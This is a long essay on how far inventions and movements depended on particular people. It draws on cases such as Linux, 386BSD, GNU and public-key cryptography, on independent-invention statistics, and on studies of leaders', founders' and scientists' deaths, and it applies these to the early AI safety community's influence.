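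Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who set the free software movement's agenda, started the GNU project in 1983 to create a complete Unix-like system that anyone could use, alter and share. By 1991 GNU had a good compiler, gcc, which translated programmers' code into machine instructions, as well as a command program called bash and many smaller tools. It still lacked a kernel, which Stallman wanted to build on top of Mach, software from Carnegie Mellon University. The GNU Project's history quotes a January 1991 newsletter, written while the developers were still waiting for the university's lawyers to decide whether Mach could be released on suitable terms. Stallman has dated the start of work on the GNU kernel, the Hurd, to 1990, but according to the newsletter, work had yet to begin and would "probably" do so if the lawyers agreed.

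That same month Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, got a computer with Intel's 386 processor. He began writing his own system in April. *What would you like to see most in minix?* (Kuoppala and Torvalds, 1991) discussed it on an internet newsgroup in late August. Torvalds had announced it as a free system that was just a hobby and "won't be big and professional like gnu". It could already run gcc and bash, and by October he had released an early version of Linux publicly.

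Torvalds soon named two systems that could have kept him from starting Linux. In January 1992 Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor who had written a small teaching system called Minix, declared the design of Linux obsolete. Torvalds replied that he would not have bothered to start if the GNU kernel had been ready the previous spring. O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999) reprints the exchange. In an interview that year or the next, which appears in Softpanorama's *The Choice of a Gnu Generation* (1993), he said that if 386BSD had been available when he began, Linux "would probably never had happened".

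These remarks are quite credible. Torvalds made the earlier one, about his own motives, within a year of starting Linux, and neither flatters him. But he also told Tanenbaum that he wrote Linux partly to teach himself about the 386, and he would still have had that reason if the GNU kernel had been finished. He might have written something anyway and kept it to himself. His remarks are also about whether *Linux* would have existed. In the scenario he describes, a free kernel is already available, so the absence of Linux would not have delayed the technology.

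The delay without Torvalds depends on how close the alternatives were, and one was very close: BSD, a version of Unix from the University of California at Berkeley. Marshall Kirk McKusick, who worked on it, explains in a chapter for O'Reilly that customers wanted Berkeley's networking code without buying AT&T's licence. Berkeley released that code in 1989. His colleague Keith Bostic then recruited volunteers over the internet to rewrite the Unix utilities from their published descriptions, and within 18 months they had replaced nearly all the important ones. In June 1991 Berkeley released a nearly complete system, missing only six kernel files that still contained AT&T's code. Bill Jolitz wrote replacements within six months and gave away the result as 386BSD, which ran on the same cheap computers as Linux.

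The runner-up lag between Linux and 386BSD was therefore about half a year or less. This measurement is fairly free of Torvalds's influence, because neither Berkeley nor Jolitz was copying Linux. Berkeley's release came out two months before Torvalds told the newsgroup about his project, and Jolitz had been publishing articles about his own work since before Linux was usable.

A lawsuit complicates the estimate. The company BSDI began selling a version of the Berkeley system in January 1992, and AT&T's subsidiary Unix System Laboratories sued. TUHS's *USL vs. BSDI Historical Archive* dates the complaint to 20 April 1992. Torvalds had started Linux a year earlier, so the suit could only have affected its later development, although people sometimes say Linux exists because of it. According to *History of FreeBSD*, a post on a forum for users of one of BSD's descendants, the suit stalled BSD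 for several years, and many people who would have contributed to BSD worked on Linux instead. McKusick's account of *4.4BSD* dates the release that ended the legal doubt to June 1994.

Without Torvalds, people with cheap computers would probably have waited between a few months and just under three years for a free kernel, depending on how much the lawsuit frightened them. The upper figure is probably too high, because BSD's progress was slow in those years partly because it was losing people to Linux. A commenter on the news site LWN (2021) wondered whether the BSD developers would also have made different choices without Linux, such as supporting cheaper hardware. But BSD also had problems unrelated to the lawsuit. Jolitz had a full-time job and could not keep up with the corrections that users sent him, and Torvalds complained in his interview that the project had produced three incompatible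 keyboard drivers. BSD's licence also let companies sell closed versions of the code, which the GNU licence that Linux adopted does not allow. So even if BSD had filled Linux's place promptly, the industry might have developed differently.

The Hurd would be a very poor runner-up for the same calculation, because after 1992 programmers who wanted a free kernel could use Linux and had much less reason to help finish another one. Tanenbaum predicted that year that everyone would be running free GNU in five years, but most people who used GNU's tools ran them on Linux, and the Hurd never became a serious rival. Measuring Torvalds's importance by the gap between Linux and a finished Hurd would give a delay of decades, some of which Linux itself may have caused.

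The short gap between Linux and 386BSD is almost no help in estimating how long a free operating system would have taken without Stallman's GNU project, because both systems depended on GNU. Torvalds said that having gcc and the other GNU tools was "very important" to getting Linux started, and his early code used every special feature of gcc he could find. The free BSD systems relied on gcc too.

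Some evidence suggests that others could have written the software GNU provided. Bostic's volunteers showed that plenty of programmers would write free utilities if someone organised them, although a compiler is a far bigger job, and his effort came several years after GNU's. On LWN (2007), a reader who objected to Stallman's taking the credit for free software pointed out that magazines used to print BASIC programs for readers to type in. This is good evidence that programmers shared code without Stallman, but weak evidence that any of them would have tried to replace all of Unix. Without GNU, the delay would probably have been a matter of years, but there is no comparison as close as the one between Linux and 386BSD with which to measure it.

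GNU's choice of kernel may have mattered as much as its tools. Thomas Bushnell, the Hurd's first chief designer, told Salus, in *The Daemon, the GNU and the Penguin*, that he had wanted to build a kernel from Berkeley's code and that this would obviously "have succeeded splendidly". A longer version of his recollection, quoted in the mailing-list thread *If not Linux, then what?*, adds that Stallman tried to work with people at Berkeley, some of whom seemed to be stalling. Bushnell refers to a Berkeley release that came out only in 1994, so he must have meant an earlier one. A GNU kernel containing Berkeley's code might also have led to Stallman being sued along with BSDI.

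If Bushnell is nevertheless right, and such a kernel could have been ready by the spring of 1991, then Torvalds, by his own account, would not have started Linux. Stallman's project would then have helped cause Linux both by supplying the tools Torvalds needed and by failing to supply the kernel that would have made his work unnecessary. Without Stallman, Torvalds would have lacked those tools and free operating systems would probably have been delayed by years, but changing only Stallman's decision about Mach might have prevented Linux and produced a free operating system sooner.

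## Independent invention as evidence that a technology was coming anyway

Independent invention occurs when two or more parties invent the same thing without learning it from each other, as with Linux and 386BSD. For about two centuries, people have used such cases to argue that a technology would have arrived even without any particular person.

The usual example is the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the United States patent office on 14 February 1876. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, Gray would probably have patented a telephone, so Bell was not necessary, and by the same reasoning neither was Gray. The real cause then seems to be what the two men had in common, such as knowledge of telegraphy and a market for faster messages. The conclusion is that these conditions would have produced a telephone at about that date without either man.

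Independent invention becomes weaker evidence as we imagine removing more of the inventors. Gray could have replaced Bell, but without either of them the invention would have depended on whoever else was working on the problem, and two names in the patent records don't show how many others there were. An invention's date can also matter even if the invention was coming anyway. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* pointed out that if important discoveries have to come in sequence, making one a year early can bring all the later ones forward.

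### Collecting examples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. Kevin Kelly writes in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found at least six people who claimed to have put electric motors on railways, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

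The American sociologist Robert Merton made a larger collection in 1961. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) puts it at 264 cases from 1600 to 1950, though other writers give 261. Like Ogburn and Thomas, Merton had to identify his cases one at a time from the historical record, but he drew a stronger conclusion. He hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work), including those that only one person seems to have made. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other people later made them again.

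Merton thought genius still mattered, because a great scientist makes discoveries that would otherwise take a large number of lesser scientists to make eventually. He was also more careful about inevitability than many people who cite him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain "still poorly identified" conditions. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned that if funders supported fewer and fewer people to work on a problem, the discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a time.

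Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, treats multiple invention as one of three kinds of evidence that technology follows a fixed path. Another is that some measured trends continue despite attempts to shift them, and his example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But chip companies used Moore's law as a target for decades when planning research, so their coordination partly caused the trend.

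Kelly's remaining evidence comes from prehistory, when people on different continents had little or no contact. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 inventions that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia and Australia. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 between the three regions, where 1 would mean identical sequences. Some of this similarity is unsurprising, since people have to make thread before they can weave cloth. The catalogue also contains only inventions that appeared in all three regions, so it cannot be used to estimate how often one region missed something that another found. The Americas offer a rough check. Their inhabitants came up with 22 of the 53 inventions, and there is apparently no record of the other 31 there. They also put wheels on toys but, as far as archaeologists can tell, never on carts.

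Kelly claims only that inventions described in general terms are inevitable. By one count, 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, so Kelly thinks the electric light was bound to come, but not Edison's version with its carbonised bamboo filament.

### Measuring how often it happens

A list of examples shows that independent invention can happen, but not how common it is. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, therefore looked for studies that started from a whole population of papers or patents. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, started from a list of famous inventions and looked for rivals to each, and his figures were very different from Clancy's.

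| Evidence | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of scientists, 1966 | Someone else publishes first | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Teams working separately on closely related proteins | 2.9% of proteins |
| US patent disputes, 1998–2014 | Two applicants claim the same invention | At most 0.02% of applications |
| US patents that block later applications | Someone later tries to patent much the same thing | Up to about 8% of patents per decade |
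| Potter's famous inventions, 1800–1970 | A rival version that worked or nearly worked | 38% of inventions |
| The same inventions | The above, plus serious attempts and workable descriptions | 55% of inventions |

Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics, and 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through on average, which doubles the figure to about 2.5 per cent for a complete project. In the same survey, around three-fifths of the scientists said that others had beaten them at least once in their careers, and Kelly considers such impressions the strongest evidence that simultaneous invention is everywhere. The two findings are compatible, because a scientist who carries out 40 projects, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of being beaten, has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least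 once.

The protein figure, from Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, is probably the most reliable. Biologists deposit new structures in a shared databank and usually keep them confidential until publication, so its dated records show when rival teams had finished the same work without seeing each other's results.

Clancy's figure of 8 per cent for patents takes more steps to derive. Examiners later cited about 14 per cent of a large sample of American patents as a reason to reject someone else's application as not new. Many applicants get round such an objection by narrowing their claims. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of these objections were serious enough to block the application, which gives the 8 per cent. He calls this an upper bound, but he also notes that it leaves out anyone who found the earlier patent in time and gave up. Some of the rejected applicants may also have been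 imitators rather than independent inventors.

Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody does so within 20 years. In the delay model, the same rate means an average wait of 33 to 50 years. Clancy thinks 10 per cent a year is plausible for an important idea. At that rate, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is 12 per cent, and the average wait is 10 years.

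Potter took about 190 inventions from a Wikipedia timeline of those that had a profound and lasting effect. He found that 105 had some kind of independent rival, and that in 72 cases the rival's version worked or came close to working. He tried to exclude copies. For example, he does not count Thomas Hancock as a second inventor of vulcanised rubber, because Hancock apparently began only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But when historians called two efforts independent, Potter generally accepted their judgment.

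Importance probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of figures. Potter chose inventions that changed history, while most of Clancy's sources cover every paper or patent in some group, and most papers and patents matter to very few people. Useful problems attract more competitors. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

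Potter also counts more cases. Julius Lilienfeld patented a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent, but almost certainly could not have built one from the materials of the time. Potter includes him because he is interested in whether someone else would have had the idea. That is reasonable, but Lilienfeld's patent is no evidence that a working transistor would have arrived on time without Bell Labs. For estimating delay, 38 per cent is the more relevant figure, but it is a share of inventions with no time limit, so it cannot be turned into a yearly rate without knowing how many years separated the rivals.

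Clancy concludes that when many people can see beforehand that an invention will be important, many of them could have invented it in the inventor's place. Ideas that look important only afterwards are the ones that might be lost without their inventor. Potter doubts there are many of these, because his list includes discoveries whose value became clear late, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of independent invention is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he did not separate these discoveries from those whose importance was clear beforehand.

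### What the lists leave out

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected only inventions that several people had made independently. A collection of inventions that only one person had made could also fill a book, and it would seem to prove that inventions depend on their particular inventors.

Merton replied that many single discoveries are multiples that somebody cut short. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard recalled dropping a set of questions when he saw that others had begun to follow the same line, and anyone who does this is left out of the count. Merton also argued that scientists would not worry so much about being first unless they expected others to get there soon, which the historian John Hedley Brooke considered among the more plausible arguments. But scientists could be wrong about that, and one who fears rivals in general may have none for a particular idea. Potter's method is a better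 answer because he picked his inventions before looking for rivals, so his sample includes the 85 for which he found none.

His sample still leaves out inventions that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Simonton offered an indirect way to estimate how many such inventions there are. He combined several lists and found that the numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more discoverers roughly followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by rare chance events. Kelly takes this as a sign that individual discoverers are interchangeable, but the same pattern could also mean that many possible discoveries are never made. Suppose a list has four discoveries made twice for every one made three times. In a Poisson distribution with an average of *m* discoverers, the ratio of triples to doubles is *m*/3, so here *m* is 0.75. The share of possible discoveries that nobody makes is then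 e^(−0.75), or 47 per cent. Another 35 per cent have one discoverer, and only 17 per cent have two or more.

Li and colleagues found that Simonton's list, Merton's and two modern datasets do not fit a Poisson distribution, because a few discoveries have far more discoverers than that distribution predicts. The calculation is therefore not a reliable estimate of what people missed, and the distribution cannot support Kelly's view either.

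Periods when scientists lost touch give more direct evidence. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. With each year of the war, the two sides' papers became less similar in topic. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans hardly studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he found that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

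An inevitabilist can reply that these were details and that both sides had the main ideas. Clancy thinks this may be right, although nobody seems to have checked how many of the most important Soviet results had American equivalents. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?* he argues that history strongly influences the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds will tend to appear eventually.

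### When the inventors learned from the same source

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's book on population. They did not copy each other, so they count as independent discoverers, and either could have replaced the other. But because both had read Malthus, their discoveries are not evidence about what would have happened without him. Similarly, if a movement taught or funded several inventors, their work can't show that the technology would have been developed without the movement. That evidence has to come from inventors outside it.

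Kelly thinks others would have found natural selection even without Malthus, and suggests Jean-Baptiste Lamarck as a candidate. But Lamarck died in 1829, almost thirty years before Darwin and Wallace announced the theory. The mistake does not refute the general claim, but it shows how easy it is to name a substitute without checking whether that person could have made the discovery.

This objection applies especially to Li and colleagues' study, which they offer as large-scale support for inevitability. They count influential papers as multiple discoveries if later authors cited the new papers and stopped citing the same earlier work, so by design the discoverers share a predecessor. They say, for example, that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the structure of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray results. The measure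 may also miss real cases. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), this happens when one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, because the measure then treats later papers that cite both as evidence that neither replaced earlier work.

The inevitabilist's best reply is that the background the inventors shared could have had substitutes too. If Malthus had not noticed that populations outgrow their food supply, someone else could have. Inventors in different countries, with different textbooks and different motives, are also much better evidence that a technology was coming anyway than two students of the same teacher. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how far back one has to go to find something all the inventors needed, and on whether it came from the movement in question.

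The philosophers Luca Tambolo and Gustavo Cevolani made a more general criticism in *Multiple discoveries, inevitability, and scientific realism* (*Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*, 2021). They accept that multiple discoveries are common but deny that this supports inevitability. They also argue that background knowledge shapes research so much that agreement between scientists is a complicated guide to whether a result is true. When laboratories share theories and instruments, their agreement does not show whether scientists with a different history would have had those theories at all. Tambolo, quoted in *Forever Trusting Who We Are. Can We Escape the Present Science?* (2020), has also pointed out that which alternative histories we find plausible depends on the knowledge we accept now. We may therefore tend to imagine alternatives close to the science we have.

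This is a serious problem for anyone who believes that every civilisation would discover quarks, but it matters less for judging the effect of a particular person or movement. Someone who asks whether Bell was replaceable in 1876 can take batteries, telegraph wires and the physics of the day as given, because Bell did not create them. The inevitabilist then only needs to claim that someone else would have invented the telephone under those conditions.

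### Public-key cryptography

Traditional ciphers require the sender and receiver to agree on a secret key in advance, which is awkward if they have never met. Public-key cryptography solves this with a pair of keys. The receiver publishes the key that anyone can use to encode a message and keeps secret the one needed to decode it. The method now protects most payments and private messages on the internet.

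James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973, which relied on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ published none of this until 1997.

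Meanwhile, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, worked out a less efficient scheme in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in 1976, with a method of agreeing keys that was essentially the same as Williamson's. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a system very similar to Cocks's, now known as RSA.

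There is no good evidence that the British work leaked to any of the Americans. Learning from the first inventor, or giving up on hearing that someone else has won, usually distorts the lag between a first inventor and a second, but GCHQ's secrecy ruled out both. The Americans were about four to six years behind Ellis with the general idea, more than three years behind Cocks and about two behind Williamson. These lags are among the cleanest measurements available of how long outsiders needed. They are not three separate tests, though, because each side already knew what to look for when it found its practical methods. Cocks knew Ellis's idea, and the inventors of RSA had read Diffie and Hellman.

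The two groups had common sources, including centuries of number theory and the arrival of cheap computing. Ellis also credited an American report from the Second World War, in which an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories had proposed that the receiver of a phone call could hide it by adding noise to the line. But GCHQ wanted to spare the armed forces the cost of distributing keys, while Diffie and Hellman were concerned with the privacy and business of ordinary people on computer networks. No single movement motivated both groups, so the case is good evidence that public-key cryptography did not depend on campaigners for privacy.

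GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography shows that others could find the idea, but it is much weaker evidence that the public would have got the technology without the American researchers. GCHQ made little use of the discovery and kept it secret for more than twenty years, so it was no substitute for Diffie and Hellman's work for banks or private citizens. Its researchers also didn't propose digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman described in 1976 and which let a receiver check who sent a message. Merkle was a closer substitute. He submitted a paper in 1975, but it did not appear until 1978, after Diffie and Hellman had made the subject much easier to take seriously. Without them, the public might have waited two more years for the basic idea, or considerably longer if editors had kept rejecting Merkle's paper.

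## Studies that compare outcomes with and without particular people or movements

Records of independent invention show that an inventor had rivals, but they seldom show what those rivals would have done without the inventor. Sometimes an important person disappears, and researchers can see what happens next.

Most departures of leaders can't be used to measure a leader's effect, because good or bad performance often causes them. Coups are less likely when growth is good, according to *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. The timing of a fatal heart attack or air crash usually has little to do with how the country or firm is doing. Such a death is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that removes or adds a cause almost at random. The researcher compares what changes after the death with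 what changes over the same period in similar cases where no leader died.

The comparison measures the difference between the person who died and whoever took over, starting from the position that person had reached by the time of death. It cannot show what would have happened if the person had never begun.

### National leaders

The economists Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. Their data covered leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They left out the 28 assassinations, since political trouble might cause both an assassination and a slump. Of the other 77 deaths, 57 had usable growth figures. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the year of death with that in the five years after it.

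On average, growth changed by only 0.1 percentage points after a leader's death. Leaders could still make a difference, because some successors are better than the leaders they replace and others are worse, and these effects can cancel out in an average. Jones and Olken therefore measured how widely the changes were spread. Their variance was 31 per cent larger around deaths than the normal ups and downs of those economies would produce.

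They converted this figure into an effect on growth. Let *θ* be the extra annual growth from having a leader who is one standard deviation better than another (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Let *σ* be the standard deviation of yearly growth, *T* the number of years on each side of the death, and *ρ* the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If *J* is the actual variance divided by the variance expected when leaders make no difference, then

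*J* = 1 + *Tθ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*σ*²

With *J* = 1.31, *T* = 5, *σ* = 6 percentage points and *ρ* = 0, *θ* is about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over a decade, that would make an economy about 16 per cent larger.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes as large as these would occur about 6 per cent of the time by one statistical test and 2 per cent by another. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the comparison back by five or six years, to dates when the leaders were still alive, and found no unusual changes.

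Replaceability depends heavily on the correlation *ρ*. If a ruling party always picks a successor with the same abilities and opinions, *ρ* is close to 1 and a leader's death changes nothing, however important they are. Likewise, if one movement trained both a founder and the founder's replacement, we could learn nothing about the movement's influence from the founder's death.

Leaders had a larger effect where they faced fewer constraints. The estimated effect rose to 2.1 percentage points a year for the 29 autocrats, and it appeared mainly in the nine cases without political parties. Jones and Olken detected no effect for the 22 leaders of more democratic countries. These groups are small, so the result for democracies does not prove that their leaders have no effect.

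William Easterly and Steven Pennings point out in *Leader Value Added* that we can learn little from Jones and Olken's result about the contribution of any particular leader. Ordinary fluctuations in growth would make the five-year averages before and after a death differ by about 3.8 percentage points (one standard deviation), while a change of leader would typically account for only about 2.1. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent a year after he died. A rise of that size after one death could easily be chance, even though forced collectivisation and the Cultural Revolution make it easy to believe that Mao was the reason. The effect of leaders becomes visible only across a large number of deaths.

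### Founders of firms

Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide did a similar study of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs who died, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022). According to CMA Australia's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, they used Norwegian tax records on 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and counted anyone who owned at least 10 per cent of a firm at its founding as an entrepreneur. In an earlier version of the study, they paired each firm whose founder had died with a similar firm, started in the same year, whose founder had lived.

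The deaths did large and lasting damage to growth and profits. Small startups suffered mainly because many closed. Larger ones tended to survive but grew much less, with an average effect on sales of about 60 per cent. The death of any senior person disrupts a young company, but Becker and Hvide found that losing an entrepreneur did more harm than losing a hired manager. This suggests that founders bring something that hired managers usually do not.

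Becker and Hvide's result is relevant to whether OpenAI needed its founders, but not to whether another laboratory would have built something like ChatGPT. A firm can depend on its founder even if its customers can buy elsewhere. When a software company in Bergen loses more than half its sales, its customers may go to a competitor, and the country may end up with about as much software as before.

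Other evidence suggests that replacing founders can help. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) examines startups financed by venture capital. In a simple comparison, firms that replaced a founder did worse, but this may be because investors are more likely to replace founders whose firms are already in trouble. To account for this, the study uses changes between 1995 and 2016 in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. These changes affected how easily a startup could hire an outside executive, whether or not it was struggling. With this method, replacing a founder appeared to improve performance.

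The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A death can remove a good founder or a bad one and may leave nobody ready to take over, while investors can choose whom to remove and have a successor waiting. A founder who is very hard to replace overnight might therefore still be worth replacing after a careful search. Ewens and Marx's estimate also applies to firms that replaced a founder because hiring had become easier, and those firms may not be typical of startups. Neither study covers firms that never opened because the would-be founder chose another career, which is the case that matters most in the dispute over the early AI safety community.

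### Star scientists

Researchers have to look beyond a person's own organisation to learn whether the work itself depends on that person. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) measured what happened to whole areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist died. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

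The researchers started with a list of 12,935 elite scientists in the United States and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. For each recent paper that one of these scientists had written as head of a laboratory, a search program found other papers on the same topic by comparing wording and subject keywords, without considering who wrote the papers or whom they cited. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields. The comparison group consisted of 31,142 subfields in which a living elite scientist of similar age had published a comparable paper in the same journal and year. Before the deaths, the number of papers followed similar trends in both groups.

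After a star died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent compared with the other subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the combined effect was an increase of about 5 per cent, which could not be reliably distinguished from no change. The co-authors had depended on the star, but the subfield as a whole went on producing at least as many papers.

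The new contributors were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, and their papers mostly did not build on the star's work. Many of these papers were important. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent of their year rose by about 38 per cent.

Azoulay and colleagues considered whether the stars had used their power to keep outsiders away. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge applications for federal medical research grants, and only three others edited journals, so few could have blocked a rival directly. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to compete with someone so eminent. Where the star had more citations than the median, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent. Where the star had fewer, the increase was about 4 per cent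 and could have been chance. These comparisons between more and less cited stars are weaker evidence than the main result, because eminence was not randomly assigned.

A historian would have had trouble spotting most of these outsiders before the death. The study is therefore some of the best evidence that a prominent person can hold substitutes back, and that counting visible rivals can exaggerate how much a field depends on its leader.

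The study is less helpful for estimating delay because Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and citations, which cannot show whether a discovery came sooner or later than it would have if the star scientist had lived. The newcomers also did not increase their total output. They moved work from other subfields, which lost at least part of what the star's subfield gained.

The result may not apply to other kinds of research. Biomedical scientists mostly work in small, fairly independent groups, and Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to have an advantage where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. They also leave open whether the pattern holds in industry. Both cautions are relevant to large AI models, which companies train on very expensive computers.

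### Why movements are harder to study

An accident doesn't remove a whole movement overnight. Movements usually grow over years, and fastest where conditions already favour their aims. For example, environmental groups might have the most members in states where voters dislike pollution, and those states might also build the most wind farms. The members may have caused the wind farms to be built, but the voters' opinions may equally have caused both. Success can also attract supporters, so the wind farms may have come before the members.

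Sociologists who study movements call this a selection problem, and it can also make a movement look weaker than it is. If campaigners against coal concentrate on places where the industry is strongest, those places may still burn more coal than others after a successful campaign. Researchers can compare places with similar income, politics and geography, but they can only adjust for differences they have measured, and public sympathy for a cause is hard to measure before people act on it.

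It can also be hard to know where to look for a movement's effects. *Gone with the Wind* (Carlos, Sine and colleagues, 2018) mentions the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol in the United States. By challenging the brewers, it unexpectedly created opportunities for companies that made non-alcoholic drinks. A study of breweries alone would have missed this. Critics of the early AI safety community claim that it also helped create companies without intending to.

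### Environmental groups and American wind power

Wesley Sine and Brandon Lee made one of the best-known attempts to measure a movement's effect on a new industry, American wind power. In *Tilting at windmills?* (2009), they related the number of wind projects that developers registered with the federal energy regulator in each state from 1978 to 1992 to the membership of environmental organisations there. Their analysis also included the amount of land with strong wind, market conditions, the supply of skilled people and state regulation.

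Sine and Lee found that states with more members of environmental groups had more attempts to start wind ventures, and that the combined direct and indirect effects of social resources, such as these groups, were larger than the effect of having land with good wind. Wind developers also need to be able to sell their electricity, and the effect of membership came through favourable state policy. Good wind, market conditions and skilled people also made more difference in states with more members.

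The ranking is suggestive, but it does not solve the selection problem. Voters who care about the environment may both join environmental groups and elect politicians who support wind power. Places with many such voters would then have more members, better policies and more projects, even if the groups had no influence. Registering a project is also only an early step, and some developers never build what they register. The study is stronger evidence that the movement affected where people tried to start wind businesses than that it affected when wind power became a practical technology.

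Comparing states also leaves out anything that affected them all, such as the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, a federal law that required electricity companies to buy power from independent producers at reasonable prices. If a national campaign had secured such a law, and the law added 20 projects in every state while local groups added another five in the states where they were strong, comparing strong states with weak ones would show an effect of five projects. The movement's true effect in the strong states would be 25.

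Comparisons can also exaggerate the effect of a person or movement. If strong environmental groups persuade a developer to build a project in Oregon instead of Idaho, the difference between the two states grows by two projects, but the national total stays the same. Similarly, after a star scientist died, other scientists moved into that scientist's subfield and did less work elsewhere.

Carlos and colleagues, who followed American wind farms from 1992 to 2007, argue that a movement's influence tends to fade as an industry grows. A new industry lacks specialised suppliers, trained workers, trade associations and the trust of officials, and a sympathetic movement can make up for some of this. Once the industry has its own suppliers and lobbyists, entrepreneurs need less help, and more of them come for the profits than for the cause. Growth can also provoke a movement against the industry.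 If they are right, an estimate based on data from 1978 to 1992 would overstate what the same number of environmentalists could achieve fifteen years later.

### Solar subsidies and the people who campaigned for them

Comparing places works badly for solar panels because manufacturers sell them worldwide. If German subsidies lead a Chinese factory to cut its costs, buyers in countries without subsidies also get cheaper panels. Researchers therefore can't use those countries to infer what would have happened if Germany had paid nothing.

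The economist Todd Gerarden dealt with this in *Demanding Innovation* (2023) by modeling the world market for solar panels. He estimated how buyers responded to prices and how manufacturers decided whether to invest in better technology, then simulated the market without consumer subsidies. In the simulations, fewer people bought panels, and manufacturers had less reason to make them cheaper. He estimated that subsidies raised worldwide adoption by about half between 2010 and 2015, not counting the effect of the extra innovation. Including that innovation increased the estimated benefits to society by at least a fifth.

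Converting such a percentage into a delay requires an assumption about how fast the unsubsidised market would have grown. At 30 per cent a year, it would have needed about a year and a half to make up a shortfall of that size, and at 10 per cent, more than four years. The result also depends on whether the model correctly describes how manufacturers would behave in a market that never existed. Gerarden's model removes the subsidies only for the years he studied, so it keeps the earlier research and public spending that had made solar panels worth subsidising.

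Gerarden's estimate concerns subsidies, and campaigners may have been only one reason that governments introduced them. Governments also wanted jobs, new industries and less dependence on imported fuel. If campaigners raised the chance of the subsidies from 40 to 70 per cent, and the subsidies increased adoption by 50 per cent, the campaigners' expected contribution through them would be 30 per cent of that increase, or a 15 per cent rise in adoption. A model of the panel market cannot estimate how much campaigners changed the chance of subsidies. That requires evidence about politics, such as what ministers had proposed before the campaign and which votes it changed.

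The campaigners could also have had a larger effect than the subsidies. In countries that offered no subsidy, they may have persuaded some households to pay extra for solar power or encouraged engineers to join the industry.

### When a movement reaches everywhere

The studies of leaders, scientists and wind power all needed comparison cases that the cause had affected less or not at all. Azoulay and colleagues could discard any comparison subfield related to the dead scientist's work and still have thousands left. The early AI safety community offers no such choice because, though small, it published openly online in English, and the field it may have influenced is international. AI researchers in different countries read the same papers and often move between the same employers. If DeepMind's success led companies in China or Canada to start similar projects, a comparison with those companies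 would understate the effect that critics want to measure.

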